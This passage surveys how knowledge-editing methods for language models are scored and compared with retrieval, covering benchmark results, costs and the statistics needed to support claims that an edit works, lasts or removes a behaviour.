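An earlier benchmark also used real errors. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) collected more than 6,000 false answers in nine domains and found that most editing methods had limited success correcting them.

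### Which scoring choice matters most?

To find the source of the gap, Yang and colleagues changed one scoring choice at a time on 3,000 QAEdit items with Llama-3-8B. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
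| Free generation, cut at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Every editor except GRACE had its largest drop in the last row. GRACE lost more than half its score as soon as an instruction came before the question, even with teacher forcing, which fits its poor results on rewordings.

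The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, free generation lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points, but then letting the model stop by itself cut the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instruction seems to help edited models finish their answers.

Some of the extra text was false. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", although the target was just "April 1st". Another correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. The second reply still gives a reader the right answer, so the 38.5% partly measures whether a model stops after giving the answer. An editor could try to fix this by including the stop token in the target answer.

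Results were worse after 1,000 edits. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5% across the three models but kept at most 20.4% of the answers to unrelated questions. The other methods averaged about 3%. Yang and colleagues report 9.3%, but that figure appears to include fine-tuning. Larger batches helped MEMIT and hurt fine-tuning, and neither reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B.

This failure applies to methods published by 2024 and isn't a limit on editing in general. In the CrispEdit experiments, which used similar scoring, models edited with either AlphaEdit or CrispEdit gave more than 70% of the new answers after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

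Scoring practice has started to change too. *EtCon* (2025) prompts the edited model to reason step by step and scores its complete reply. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores with both teacher forcing and free generation.

### Rankings depend on the test

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that a scoring rule can inflate some methods' scores more than others', so the scores may not show which method is best. They compared MEMIT and LoRA with two methods that leave the weights unchanged. One puts every edit in the prompt, and the other retrieves the four edits closest to the question. The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time.

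| Scoring rule | MEMIT | LoRA | All edits in prompt | Retrieved edits | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted answer more probable than the alternative | 86.6% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 61.4% |
| Tokens right with teacher forcing | 31.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 46.2% | 44.2% | 51.1% | 50.5% | 20.0% |

MEMIT ranks first under CounterFact's usual scoring rule, last with teacher forcing and third when the model writes its own answer. The scores combine edited facts with neighbouring facts that should stay the same, which is why the unedited model does so well in the first row. On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% when it wrote its own answers, beating all four editing methods. A comparison without the unedited model would not have shown this.

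The ranking of methods also depends on the number of edits. On MQuAKE and RippleEdits, both prompt-based methods beat MEMIT with small batches, but MEMIT's scores fell less as the batches grew. On zsRE and CounterFact, putting every edit in the prompt failed with batches larger than 64 because they no longer all fit. MEMIT also did the least damage on two general language tests. The retrieval method added four edits to every question, even when none was relevant.

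Tests that let an edited model write freely need a reliable way to score its answers. Pohl and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the target string, which sometimes gave credit to replies that mentioned the target for another reason. One edit was meant to make GPT-J say that the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and was born in Rome, so the reply counted as correct.

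A judge model can be worse than simple string matching at scoring replies. In a hand check of 200 items, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88–92% of replies, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B as a judge agreed on 90–96%, but the smaller Mistral-7B agreed on only 63–76%.

### Is editing better than the alternatives?

Papers on weight editing often leave retrieval out of their comparisons. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) both exclude it because it doesn't change a model's parameters. That is a reasonable way to define a research topic, but someone whose chatbot still names Keir Starmer needs to know which method, including retrieval, will correct it best.

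Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight consecutive groups, built from differences between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. They also tested reworded questions, questions in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective, similar facts that should stay the same, and two-step questions that combine two of the new facts.

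The edits are real changes to Wikidata, but some don't reflect a change in the world. For example, one question is about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who lived about 900 years ago. The benchmark therefore tests adding obscure facts as well as replacing outdated ones. Before any updates, the five models in the study failed 82% of the questions on average.

On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer but returned to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits. Retrieval stored each question with its answer and added the two closest matches to the prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions, as expected, since it had stored those exact questions. It also correctly answered 78.6% of the reworded questions and 66.2% of those in a character's voice.

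Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA also beat the specialised editors without slowing the model's answers. Its accuracy declined as updates accumulated, but blending the adapter weights after each group of updates kept it working through the whole benchmark.

Retrieval barely helped with two-step questions. It found both necessary facts in only 10% of cases, probably because the question doesn't name the entity that connects them. Splitting the question into steps, as MeLLo does, could help retrieval find both. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

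Thede and colleagues tested editors published between 2022 and 2024. StableEdit later got through 500,000 edits from the same benchmark, so collapse isn't inevitable at this scale. But its scores come from a separate experiment and don't show whether it would beat retrieval.

Ren and colleagues compared more recent editors with a simple retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). They had the models generate answers freely and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge them. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after more than 1,000 sequential zsRE edits. Locality here appears to be the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, since the unedited model scores only 14.3%.

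| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

SCR's largest lead over AlphaEdit was on portability. It also did better on ELKEN, a dataset of events that can each change several facts. After sequential updates, SCR correctly answered 53.0% of the questions about an event's consequences, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit.

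SCR had the best average score in every comparison with weight editors, but not the best score on every criterion. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME reached 68.5% reliability and SCR 49.3%. A stricter check measured how many answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same after sequential updates. SCR preserved 46.0%, far more than AlphaEdit's 1.3% but less than WISE's 67.2% or GRACE's 100%. Some of the changed answers may have differed only in wording.

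An editing method's results also depend on its settings and on the model being edited. On zsRE, raising one of AlphaEdit's penalties from 1 to 10 increased its reliability after sequential edits to Llama-3.1 from 37.2% to 66.7%, but it scored almost zero on Llama-2 and Mistral with either setting. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence about another.

Reasoning models need separate tests because they can start with the edited answer and then reject it as they reason. One edit was meant to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B falsely name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no" and finally answered Clovis I. A test that scored only the first word would have counted the edit as a success.

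### What retrieval costs

Retrieval has to run again for every question. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) lists three drawbacks: the search takes time, the retrieved text makes the prompt longer, and the stored text takes up space. In the WikiBigEdit experiments, retrieval at most doubled the time to answer a question. It also fails if the search misses the relevant fact.

Ren and colleagues' timings show how many questions a model must answer before editing saves time overall. With 1,000 facts, Llama-3.1-8B took 1.75 seconds per question using SCR and 0.83 seconds after editing with AlphaEdit. Storing a fact for SCR took almost no time, whereas each AlphaEdit edit took 14.07 seconds. A thousand edits would take about 14,070 seconds and save 0.92 seconds per question, so it would take roughly 15,300 questions to make up for the editing time.

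A busy chatbot would soon pass that number, but its answers would be less accurate. In the same comparison, AlphaEdit gave the new answer 74.0% of the time and SCR 84.8%. The break-even point also depends on the editor. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) measured times from under a second per edit for MALMEN to 21.2 seconds for PMET.

An edit could still be preferable when a device has too little memory for longer prompts, or when an application needs answers faster than retrieval allows. It could also help someone who publishes a model's weights and can't make every user attach a database of corrections. An edit may also be preferable when the aim is to change behaviour and there is no single fact to retrieve, although an instruction in the prompt is then the obvious alternative to test.

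For a fact like who the British prime minister is, a stored sentence is a better default than a weight edit. A maintainer can read it, check it and delete it when the prime minister changes again. Adding a weight edit as a backup could do harm. With 1,000 zsRE facts, combining AlphaEdit with SCR raised reliability only from 84.8% to 85.3%, but cut portability from 46.3% to 29.5%.

### What a random sample can establish

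Whichever method someone chooses, they can test only some of the questions that people will ask. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent random prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
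| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an edit succeeds on all 300 test prompts, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%. One failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

The bound applies only to the population that the prompts were sampled from. If they are random questions from English-speaking users, it doesn't cover questions in Hindi. Even a sample from all users can leave the failure rate for a small group uncertain. If 5% of the questions are in Hindi, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in Hindi is 18%. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts from an attacker, who will look for ones that fail instead of choosing them at random.

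Prompts also have to be independent. Three rewordings for each of 100 edits make 300 prompts, but rewordings of the same edit will often pass or fail together. If they always did, the 300 prompts would count as only 100, and the upper bound would be 3%.

The sample must also be new. Suppose someone tests 20 editors, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on 300 separate prompts per editor. The chance that at least one editor passes all its prompts is about 63%. To get a valid bound on the failure rate of the editor they pick, they would have to test it again on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

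Marking errors can matter more than sample size. Ren and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 96% of 250 replies. If all the disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had accepted, the true failure rate could be about 4% even when the judge passes every reply. To support a claimed failure rate as low as 1%, people should check a large share of the replies themselves.

Testing for side effects takes fewer questions if the evaluator uses the same ones before and after the edit. Suppose an edit corrects 2% of a model's answers and makes another 2% wrong. About 1,100 questions would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. With different questions before and after, the evaluator would need about 11,400 in each test for a model with 70% accuracy. Overall accuracy would be unchanged even though 2% of the answers had become wrong,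 so the evaluator should count those separately.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each claim about an edit needs its own test, with a control to show what would have happened without the edit and a comparison to show whether another method would have done better.

| Claim | Test | Control | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on this prompt | Judge the full, freely written reply | Unedited model, same prompt | New fact placed in the prompt |
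| Correct across wordings | New random sample of users' questions, with separate results for each language and type of question | Unedited model, same questions | Retrieval with a real search |
| Harmless elsewhere | Neighbouring facts, unrelated facts and ordinary tasks, before and after | Unedited model, same questions | Retrieval, and fine-tuning on the same facts |
| Lasting | Repeat the tests above after more edits, further training and compression | Similar facts from pretraining, and an unedited model with the same later changes | Retrieval from a stored copy of the fact |
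| Behaviour removed | New attacks on the edited model, plus a proof for a stated region where possible | Unedited model under equally strong attacks | Further safety training, or an instruction in the prompt |

For the second claim, the sample should include negated questions and conversations that mention the old answer, because edits often failed on both. Facts the model learned in training can serve as an additional control for the negated questions.

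A claim that an edit lasts holds only for the later changes to the model that someone has tested. Results in the retention experiments varied widely with the model, the editor and the kind of later training, so a maintainer has to repeat the tests after each new version.

The hardest claim to support is that an edit has removed a behaviour entirely. Passing three hundred tests can show that the behaviour is rare among ordinary requests, which may be enough if each failure does little harm. But tests that look only at a model's outputs can miss a small set of inputs that still trigger it. If the behaviour is dangerous, a developer without proof that it is gone should assume that someone may find a way to bring it back, and keep other safeguards in place.
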